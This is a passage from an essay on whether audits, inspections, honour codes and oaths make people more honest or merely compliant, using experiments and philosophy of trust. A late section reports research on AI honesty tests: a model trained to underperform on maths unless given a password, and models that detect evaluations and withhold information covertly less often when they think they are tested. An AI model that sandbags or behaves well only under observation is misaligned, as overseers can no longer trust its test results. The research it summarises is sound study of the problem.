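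The inspections were also more frequent in the city centre and in the early afternoon, so the inspected passengers may have differed from the others. Adjusting for the time, the place, the line and the passengers' apparent characteristics reduced the effect on payers only slightly, to about 15 percentage points, so such differences probably do not explain all of the effect.

A more serious limit is that everyone in the study lived in a city with ticket inspections. The study compares passengers who had just met inspectors with passengers who hadn't met any that day. Galeotti and colleagues treat an inspection as a reminder that the system exists, and they measured honesty once, in the street just after the ride. Aristotle's claim is about years of training, so the results don't contradict it. Reminding people of enforcement might briefly make them less honest even if growing up with it had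 made them more honest.

### Growing up under enforced rules

Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) looked for such long-term effects. They ran a version of the Zurich die experiment with more than 2,500 young people in 23 countries, and ranked the countries by how common corruption, tax evasion and political fraud were. Participants from countries where people often broke these rules claimed more money on average. The ranking used data from 2003, when most participants were children, so they can't have caused the corruption it measured. But the countries differ in wealth and history as well as in enforcement, and children may learn how honest to be from their parents rather than from how the law is enforced.

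Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let diplomats in New York ignore parking tickets. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that diplomats from highly corrupt countries ran up many unpaid tickets, while those from countries such as Norway and Sweden had almost none. The Norwegians and Swedes seem to resemble Aristotle's well-brought-up citizen, who keeps to the rules after the penalty has gone. However, a Norwegian diplomat might have feared embarrassment at home, and parking illegally doesn't require a lie. When the city began to take away offenders' diplomatic plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. This is strong evidence that penalties control conduct, but it doesn't show that they improve anyone's character.

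Only an experiment can rule out such differences between groups. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand (2016) had some people play a cooperation game with partners they were likely to meet again, so selfishness tended to hurt them later, while others played with partners they would probably not meet again. All of them then played different games with strangers, where selfishness could not hurt them later. Those who had got used to cooperating gave more away. Incentives had produced a habit that carried over to situations without them, as Aristotle would expect, at least for the length of a laboratory session. However, the habit was generosity, not honesty, and it developed without inspections or fines.

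### What monitored workers do elsewhere

Unlike a passenger, a worker who is monitored still has an employer she can punish or reward in response. The economists Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder hired students to take home boxes of euro coins, identify each coin and return the boxes by a deadline. They checked some students' work for mistakes, with mild or harsh penalties, and told others that nobody would check. They could also count late returns and missing coins, which they didn't penalise.

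Checking the students' work improved their accuracy only when the penalties were harsh, but it made them less punctual whether the penalties were harsh or not. About a tenth of the students stole coins, whether or not anyone was checking their work. Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating against the employer's distrust. If so, they retaliated by being late rather than by stealing, which suggests that people who resent being checked may still have standards about money.

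Distrust alone can provoke this reaction. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), one participant chose how many of his 120 points to give up, and another received double that number. The recipient could impose a small minimum or leave the choice free. When the minimum was 10 points, people gave about 17 on average if the recipient imposed it and about 23 if he didn't. The experiment measured effort or generosity, not honesty, and Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found a weaker effect when they repeated it in 2012. But the result supports Aristotle's remark that people resent a person who restrains them, and it fits the link between resentment and false claims in the call-centre study.

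Ada's firm could make the audit less insulting by routinely auditing everyone, including the directors, so that she would have less reason to take it as a judgement on her. But the inspections in Lyon also applied to everyone on board, and payers still became less honest.

### Honour codes

American colleges with traditional honour codes are real counterparts of Westacott's Probity College. Their students pledge not to cheat and often take exams without supervision. In a survey published in 1993, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño asked more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges how often they had cheated. Students at colleges with honour codes admitted to less cheating, and McCabe and Treviño found similar differences in later surveys.

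These differences may have little to do with the codes. Suppose that half of the students who choose a college with a code would never cheat anywhere, compared with 30% of students elsewhere, and that everyone else cheats. Then 50% of students at the first college cheat and 70% at the others, even though the code changed nobody's behavior. Colleges with codes also tend to be small, private and residential, so students know each other better and have more to lose from a bad reputation. The surveys also rely on students admitting that they cheated, and those who have signed a pledge may be more ashamed to admit breaking it, which would make the codes look more effective than they are.

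It is also unclear what we could conclude if the codes did work. Many require students to report each other, and some colleges have punished a first offence with expulsion. Students there face fewer cameras, but hundreds of classmates could report them. McCabe and Treviño themselves attribute much of the codes' influence to a campus culture in which students see that others take cheating seriously. A college that copied the pledge without that culture might see no benefit.

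### Reminders, signatures and oaths

If constraint can crowd out a person's own standards, it might be better to appeal to those standards directly. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, tried this with the Ten Commandments reminder. Students who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed to have solved about 1.5 fewer number puzzles than students who had tried to recall ten books. The result failed to replicate in Verschuere's study of 19 laboratories, where the Commandments group claimed 0.11 more than the books group.

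The retracted 2012 paper on signing forms at the top also relied on reminding people of their standards. It reported that a car insurer's customers declared about 10% more mileage if they signed first. In 2020, its five authors and two colleagues published six further studies, including a direct replication with 1,235 people, in which signing first made no difference. They also released the insurance data. Other researchers then noticed that the reported distances were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 miles, with hardly any customers above that, an implausible pattern for real driving. By then, governments and companies had relied on the paper's findings to try the idea on real forms.

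Promises have done better than reminders. A British Psychological Society digest describes an experiment in which young people could peek at the answers to a test. Of those who peeked, 84% denied it when first asked. After they discussed the morality of lying and promised to tell the truth, only 65% lied when the experimenter asked again. In a second experiment, the same researchers, Angela Evans and Kang Lee, found that neither the discussion nor repeating the question was enough without the promise.

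The best evidence on adults comes from a trial of honesty oaths, in which people commit to honesty before they act. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) tested 21 oaths, proposed and selected by 44 researchers, against a no-oath condition. The 21,506 participants, from Britain and the United States, played an online game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved evasion.

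The other 11 oaths had no clear effect. Neither experts nor laypeople could identify the most effective ones in advance, though Zickfeld and colleagues report that the experts came closer. A firm therefore can't assume that an oath it writes will work. Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues (2019) found that a signed oath halved lying in a laboratory game when the instructions called a false statement a lie, but had a weaker effect when they used neutral terms. Perhaps an oath works best when it stops people from telling themselves that they aren't really lying.

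The oaths in these experiments carried no penalty, so they were a much weaker external constraint than an audit. An oath gives people another reason to be truthful, because lying would also break their word, but this matters only to those who already care about keeping promises. Ben would sign without feeling bound by the oath. Eric, who wants to be accurate but gives in to temptation, is more likely to benefit. The trials also measured honesty soon after the oath, so they show that oaths can bring out a standard people already hold, not that oaths can create one.

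### When the audit is worth having

These results are easier to reconcile if we ask what a constraint leaves uncovered. Suppose a firm's audit stops all lies in the reports it covers but makes bookkeepers more likely to lie in the rest. Let *a* be the share of temptations in which they would lie without any audit, and *b* the higher share in which they lie outside its reach. If the audit covers a share *c* of all temptations, it reduces the total number of lies only if

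(1 − *c*) × *b* < *a*, or equally *c* > 1 − *a*/*b*.

With the figures for paying passengers in Lyon, *a* is 0.32 and *b* is 0.51, so the audit would have to cover more than about 37% of temptations. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the effect in Lyon is real, lasts indefinitely and is equally strong among bookkeepers. On that assumption, a thorough audit would still reduce lying, but a conspicuous check on one report in ten would increase it.

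An audit that reduces the number of lies may still make people less honest. External constraint seems most likely to do harm when people take it as a sign of distrust, or when it gives them something to hide, as it did for the children who expected to get in trouble for peeking. Separate penalties for making a mistake and for concealing it would help with the second problem, provided that admitting a mistake is punished much less than hiding one. The case that constraint can lastingly improve honesty is strongest for young children who face mild pressure and then have to manage alone, but it depends heavily on small experiments from the 1960s and 1970s.

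There is very little evidence about adults under long and strict constraint. None of these experiments followed people through years of monitoring and then tested them without it, which we would need to predict how Ben will behave after a ten-year audit. Kelman's work suggests it would matter whether anyone had given Ben a reason for accuracy besides the penalty. Lepper's suggests the firm should have loosened the audit gradually, so that Ben sometimes resisted a small bonus with little to stop him. Both are sensible to try, but the firm would be guessing about whether they work.

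## How can an observer tell honesty from compliance?

An observer who wants to know whether someone is more like Ada or more like Ben can start with a guess and revise it after each report. Suppose the firm hires a new bookkeeper, and her manager thinks there is a 60% chance that she is honest and a 40% chance that she is merely compliant. The odds that she is honest are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Each time he learns that a report of hers was true, probability theory tells him to multiply the odds by

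(chance of a true report from an honest person) ÷ (chance of a true report from a compliant one).

Under a complete audit both chances are 1, so he multiplies the odds by 1 for each true report. After 100 true reports, the odds are still 1.5 and the probability is still 60%.

Suppose she thinks nobody is checking, a false figure would earn her money, and the manager finds out later whether she told the truth. Say that honest people tell the truth on 95% of such occasions and compliant people on 50%. (Ben would tell the truth much less often, so he would be easier to identify.) One true report raises the odds that she is honest to 1.5 × 0.95/0.5 = 2.85, a probability of 2.85/3.85, or 74%. Five true reports raise them to 1.5 × 1.9⁵, or about 37, a probability of 97%.

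A lie would change his mind even more. It would multiply the odds that she is honest by 0.05/0.5, so a single lie at the start would reduce the probability from 60% to 13%.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the reports are independent, meaning that once we know which type she is, learning that one report is true doesn't change the probability that the next one is. This could easily be wrong, because a compliant bookkeeper might need money in some months and not in others. Five true reports from a month when she didn't need any would be little better evidence of honesty than one.

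### When the speaker suspects a test

The new bookkeeper may also suspect that the manager is testing her. Suppose she does so on 80% of occasions, independently each time, and always tells the truth when she does. An honest person then tells the truth with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99, and a compliant one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Each true report multiplies the odds that she is honest by only 1.1. Five true reports raise the odds from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.1⁵, or about 2.4, which is a probability of 71%. The manager would need about 34 true reports to become as confident as five made him before.

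It may be more realistic to assume that a suspicious person stays suspicious. If there is an 80% chance that she suspects a test every time and a 20% chance that she never does, five true reports raise the probability that she is honest to only 64%. After 100 true reports it falls back to 60%, because even the honest type would probably lie at least once in 100 unwatched temptations. A perfect record that long is mostly a sign that she thought someone was checking.

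Suspicion does not weaken the evidence from a lie. When suspicion is independent, an honest person lies with probability 0.01 and a compliant one with probability 0.10, so a lie still lowers the manager's estimate that the person is honest from 60% to 13%. If people can easily recognise his tests, he will see few lies, but he can learn much more from those than from the many true reports.

### What people conclude from watched behaviour

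People rarely do this arithmetic, and experiments suggest that they can give watched behaviour too little credit or too much. In 1958, the psychologist Lloyd Strickland asked participants to supervise two subordinates, neither of whom was a genuine participant. They monitored one subordinate more than the other, though both performed alike. Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018) report in *How Monitoring Influences Trust* that the supervisors placed less trust in the subordinate they had monitored more. Pfeffer, who teaches organisational behaviour at Stanford, adds that when the supervisors could choose whom to watch more closely on a second task, they chose the same person again.

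The supervisors had some reason to trust the watched subordinate less than the other, because good work under supervision is weaker evidence of reliability than good work without it. But they would have been wrong to think worse of her than they did at the start, since she had done nothing wrong and chance had decided whom they watched. Comparing their trust in the two subordinates doesn't show whether they made this mistake. Continuing to watch her would make sense if they only wanted to prevent bad work, since they knew less about her, but it was the wrong choice if they wanted to find out whether she needed watching.

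Contracts can have a similar effect. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a 2002 study in which binding contracts seemed to keep people from seeing each other's cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness, apparently because people attributed the cooperation to the contract.

Schweitzer and colleagues found the opposite error in a game played for money. In each round, the first player could pass points to the second. The points quadrupled, and the second player chose how many to return. The first player saw this choice only in some rounds, and in one version of the game both players knew beforehand which ones. In that version, second players returned more than the first player had passed in 88% of the observed rounds but in only 35% of the unobserved ones. Of the 42 second players, 30 cooperated more when observed, and only six cooperated every time. First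 players nevertheless passed points in 83% of the unobserved rounds, compared with 94% of the observed ones.

In a simpler version with students in Singapore, Schweitzer and colleagues paid some first players to predict what their partners would do. These predictions were wrong in 45% of unobserved rounds, and 83% of the mistakes were too optimistic. A first player became about four percentage points more likely to pass money in an unobserved round each time she saw her partner return money, and about 17 points less likely each time she saw him keep it. She was right to give more weight to the failures, but she should have given the successes very little, since most people cooperated when they knew their partner could see them. In another experiment, some first players could also see how other pairs behaved in both kinds of round, which should have made the pattern obvious. They still passed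 money about as often as players who couldn't.

It is not clear why people were suspicious of supervised workers but too trusting in these games. Strickland's participants compared two people who differed only in how much they were supervised, which may have drawn attention to the supervision, while someone dealing with a single partner has no such comparison. The games also measured sharing rather than honesty, since a player could keep the money without lying. But if managers are like the first players, the larger danger for Ben's firm is that after ten years of accurate reports, someone will decide Ben no longer needs an auditor.

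### Learning means allowing some lies

Ichino and Muehlheusser (2003), in *How often should you open the door?*, ask how closely an employer should watch new workers who will be difficult to dismiss later. Some workers in their model always make an effort, while others shirk when it is worth the risk. If the employer watches everyone constantly during probation, both types work hard and he can't tell them apart. Checking too much is therefore a mistake even if checks cost nothing. They compare this with a woman who stays close to her fiancé day and night to find out whether he is faithful, and never learns how he behaves when she isn't there.

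To adapt the model to bookkeepers, suppose that keeping the job is worth 2,000 to each compliant bookkeeper, and that their possible gains from a false figure are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. The firm checks each report with probability *q* and dismisses anyone it catches. A compliant bookkeeper then lies if she would gain more than *q* × 2,000.

| Chance of a check | Share of compliant bookkeepers who lie | Share of compliant bookkeepers the firm catches |
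|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% or more | 0% | 0% |

The firm catches the most liars when it checks a quarter of the reports, but half of the compliant bookkeepers then lie, and it misses most of them. If 60 out of 100 new bookkeepers are honest and never lie, the firm dismisses five of the 40 compliant ones, and the honest share of the remaining 95 is 63%. More opportunities to lie would reveal more compliant bookkeepers but also lead to more false accounts.

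Some evidence suggests that real workers differ in this way. Ichino and Muehlheusser cite a study of new employees at a large Italian bank, 42% of whom were never absent during or after probation. The rest were absent more often, on average, once probation ended. Some of them may have gone to work ill while they could still easily lose their jobs, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they were shirking.

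The manager who learned a lot from five unwatched reports faces the same dilemma. With the figures above, an honest bookkeeper tells 0.25 lies in five reports on average, and a compliant one tells 2.5. Before he knows which type she is, he should expect 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.15 lies, so he can't run the test if he can't accept any lies.

Hidden checks can reduce the risk. The bookkeeper only has to believe that a lie might succeed, so a manager can secretly compare her figures with the bank's and correct a false one before anyone relies on it. He can't do this when he has no independent way to check what she says. For example, if he wants to know whether Ada will warn him frankly about a customer who sounded nervous on the telephone, he will at some point have to act on her warning or her silence.

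### Small lies and large ones

A manager can also limit the damage by starting with small temptations. This assumes that honesty in small matters predicts honesty in large ones, as Aristotle thought. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (IV.7, 1127a–b), he says that someone who is truthful in speech and in the way he lives when nothing depends on it will be even more truthful when something is at stake. Such a person already avoids falsehood for its own sake, and then he will also avoid it because it is disgraceful.

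This is plausible as a claim about character, because a person who dislikes falsehood for its own sake still has that reason to be honest when someone offers him money. But an observer can't see his reason, and Ben also tells the truth when lying would gain him nothing. To use Aristotle's remark, the manager would first have to know that the bookkeeper loves the truth, so it doesn't help him much.

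People who lie for no reason may still be honest in other matters, though they would presumably lie for a good reason too. Aristotle calls a man who boasts without any purpose foolish rather than bad, and thinks worse of someone who boasts for money. He treats honesty in agreements separately, as part of justice. A man might exaggerate the size of every fish he catches and still keep perfect accounts. Hartshorne and May found only weak correlations between different kinds of cheating in schoolchildren, which suggests that such people are common.

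A small bribe is a better test than no bribe. Imagine 100 bookkeepers, of whom 20 would falsify a figure for a bribe of 10, 30 would do it for 1,000 but not for 10, and 50 would refuse both. Before any test, there is a 50% chance that a given bookkeeper would refuse 1,000. That chance rises to 50/80, or 62.5%, if she refuses 10, and falls to zero if she accepts it. The manager again learns more from a failure, assuming that anyone who would lie for a small sum would also lie for a larger one.

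In the pooled coin and die studies, people lied roughly as much for 50 dollars as for a few cents, and people were more likely to report a lost wallet when it held more money. This is the best evidence on stakes, but these studies compared different people who faced different sums, so we can't tell whether someone who was honest about a small sum would have been honest about a large one.

*Split or Steal?* (2012), by Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler, examined choices over much larger sums on the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two finalists secretly chose whether to split a prize or try to steal all of it, usually after each had told the other that they would split. The prizes averaged more than 20,000 dollars, and about half of the finalists chose to split. Finalists were surprisingly willing to cooperate when the prize was a few hundred dollars, which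 would matter to most people at home but looked tiny next to the usual prizes. So how tempting a sum is seems to depend on what people compare it with. A bookkeeper who handles millions every day may refuse a bribe of 1,000 because it isn't worth her trouble, and her refusal would tell the manager little about her honesty.

### Audits, admissions and corrections

An employer can collect evidence about honesty in several ways, and the ones that prevent the most lies are often not the most informative. The table compares four of them.

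| Method | What it can reveal | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced check | Whether she tells the truth when she thinks nobody is checking | She may suspect a check, and some statements can't be checked |
| Random audit | Whether she tells the truth when the gain from lying is greater than the expected penalty | A compliant person also tells the truth when the expected penalty is greater |
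| Costly admission | Whether she will give something up to correct the record | She may expect someone to find out anyway, or expect to gain from seeming honest |
| Volunteered correction | Whether she notices and cares that someone has a false belief | The observer doesn't know how many corrections she could have made |

In a random audit, people know the chance of a check but not which statements the auditor will examine. Schweitzer and colleagues tested a version of this in their first experiment. When second players knew only that each round had an 80% chance of being observed, they cooperated in 83% of rounds, and when the chance was 40%, they cooperated in 71%. Both figures are about twice the rate in rounds that players knew would be unobserved. Random audits therefore extend compliance to statements that nobody checks. This makes the accounts more accurate, but it also makes Ben harder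 to tell apart from Ada.

Suppose a false figure is worth 500 and the penalty is 2,000. If the auditor checks one report in ten, the expected penalty is 200 and Ben would lie, so a true report is evidence of honesty. If the auditor checks three in ten, the expected penalty is 600 and Ben would tell the truth. The manager therefore has to know roughly what each bookkeeper stood to gain to tell which true reports are evidence of honesty.

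Admissions that hurt the person making them can be much stronger evidence. Suppose that honest bookkeepers admit an expensive mistake that nobody would otherwise have found 40% of the time, and compliant ones 4% of the time. One such admission multiplies the odds that a bookkeeper is honest by ten, which raises the manager's estimate from 60% to 94%. But the person must stand to lose more than they gain by the admission. Hal might tell a customer about a scratch on a car so that she will believe what he says about the engine. And if Nora thinks the auditor will find her mistake next week, she may confess only to get a lighter penalty.

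Volunteered corrections are especially useful for finding out about misleading omissions, which auditors find hard to score. If Ada's manager misreads a figure and she tells him without being asked, she has shown that she noticed his mistake and wanted to correct it. However, a bonus for every correction would give Ben a reason to plant errors and then correct them. A bookkeeper who never corrects anything may simply be careful, so the manager should not hold that against her.

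Some employers use written integrity tests, which ask applicants about their attitudes to theft or their own past behaviour. Applicants who want the job have a reason to give the answers the employer wants. A 2012 review by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that, after a statistical correction for unreliable measures of misconduct, test scores had a correlation of 0.42 with self-reported misconduct but only 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records. Someone who admits to bad attitudes on a test may also be more willing to admit to bad behaviour in a survey, which would explain part of the gap. Employers' records also omit any misconduct that nobody discovered.

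### Is it fair to test people secretly?

Some police forces run a more direct integrity test. For example, an undercover officer might hand in a wallet full of cash to see whether the officer on duty records all of it. Such a test copies a real temptation and puts nobody else's money at risk, so it comes close to providing the evidence an observer needs. But the tester has to deceive the officer being tested.

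If people have a right not to be deceived, as Um thinks, they can presumably agree to give some of it up. A force could tell all its recruits that it sometimes runs secret tests, and let those who object find other work. This seems much fairer than testing people who never agreed to it, but it makes the tests less informative, because officers who know they could be tested at any time may treat every lost wallet as a test. The manager's test has the same problem when the bookkeeper suspects him 80% of the time.

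The temptation should also resemble those that the job already involves. A bookkeeper who would never falsify the firm's accounts for a bonus might do so if a stranger offered her a million, and the tester would have caused the wrongdoing he was trying to detect. An employer also has to decide what to do with people who fail. Suppose a manager gives 100 new bookkeepers one unwatched temptation each. With the figures used above, 3 of the 60 honest ones and 20 of the 40 compliant ones will lie. If he dismisses everyone who lies, about one in eight of those dismissed will be honest, so a second test would be fairer than dismissal after a single lie.

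Secret tests are harder to justify between friends. The philosopher Annette Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive having its roots inspected, even if they were healthy before. A woman who learns that her friend left money on the table to see if she would take it may well feel insulted, whatever the result. Police officers can more easily accept tests as part of the job, because people can't choose which officer they hand a wallet to.

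### Honesty tests for AI systems

Researchers who test language models also have to separate lies from errors. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Evans and colleagues had worried that nobody could tell what a model believes. One way to address this is to ask the same question under different pressure. Wang and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, answered correctly when the user asked neutrally but incorrectly when the user seemed to intend harm. Ignorance can't easily explain such errors. In five settings where models often lied, training on examples of honest answers to unrelated questions raised the average rate of honest responses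 from 27% to 52%, and prompts encouraging honesty raised it further, to 65%. Wang and colleagues admit that belief is harder to establish in some of the settings, including one where they had trained a model to do worse at mathematics unless the question contained a password.

Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to take covert actions, such as withholding information from the people overseeing them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish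 tests from real use. A good result on an honesty test is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because the model, like a bookkeeper who suspects a test, may be behaving well only because it thinks it is being tested.

### Would anyone call the watched speaker trustworthy?

A firm can count on its bookkeeper's reports while the auditor is there, even if it doesn't know whether she is honest. Many philosophers would call this reliance, not trust. Reliance is counting on someone's behaviour for any reason, while trust, on most accounts, also involves counting on something in the person. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, a firm that learns its auditor checked nothing for a year might be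 alarmed at what the bookkeeper could have written, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by her if it had only ever counted on the auditor.

Social scientists often use "trust" more broadly. Robbins (2016) argues that social constraints increase trust, but only to the extent that people attribute each other's good behaviour to the situation. This makes sense if trust includes reliance, though it would sound paradoxical if trust required confidence in someone's character. Someone who thinks that Ben is accurate because of the audit has good reason to rely on him more when the audit becomes stricter.

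The political scientist Russell Hardin comes closest to calling Ben trustworthy. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argues that I trust you when I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. Ben wants to keep his job, so he has a selfish reason to give the firm what it wants. On Hardin's view, he may therefore be trustworthy, but only about audited figures. Even this is doubtful, because Hardin requires more than interests that happen to coincide. If the government employed the auditor and fined Ben for every false figure, his reports would be just as accurate, but he would have no reason to consider the firm's interests.

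Baier and Karen Jones both think trust involves goodwill. For Baier, to trust someone is to make yourself vulnerable to her ill will, or to her lack of goodwill, without expecting either. Jones, in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), describes trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that she will be directly moved by the thought that you are counting on her. Ben fails this test because he is moved by the thought of the auditor. Ada probably passes it, though she might report accurately to a manager she dislikes. If goodwill means personal warmth, she is honest with him but not trustworthy, which seems wrong. Jones's condition about being counted on fits her better, since she can dislike her manager and still care that he is depending on her figures.

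Katherine Hawley's account avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), she argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to keep it. Both bookkeepers made such a commitment when they accepted the job, and both have kept it. Hawley thinks someone can be trustworthy in a specific respect whatever their motives, so she could call Ben trustworthy about his audited reports. It is less clear that she could call him a trustworthy person. In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), she describes trustworthiness in general as avoiding commitments one won't fulfil, and Ben's commitment was to report accurately, with or without an audit.

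When we know only that a speaker told the truth under complete surveillance, Hardin would therefore let us call her trustworthy about what she said there if she had the right sort of interest, and Hawley would if she had made a commitment. Baier and Jones would want to know more about her. Hawley's view is attractive for ordinary business, where people want others to keep their agreements and have little right to ask about their motives. But the firm may have to decide whom to send to a branch office with no auditor, and both bookkeepers will promise to report accurately from there. It needs to know which of them would keep the promise, and it can't learn that from their audited reports.
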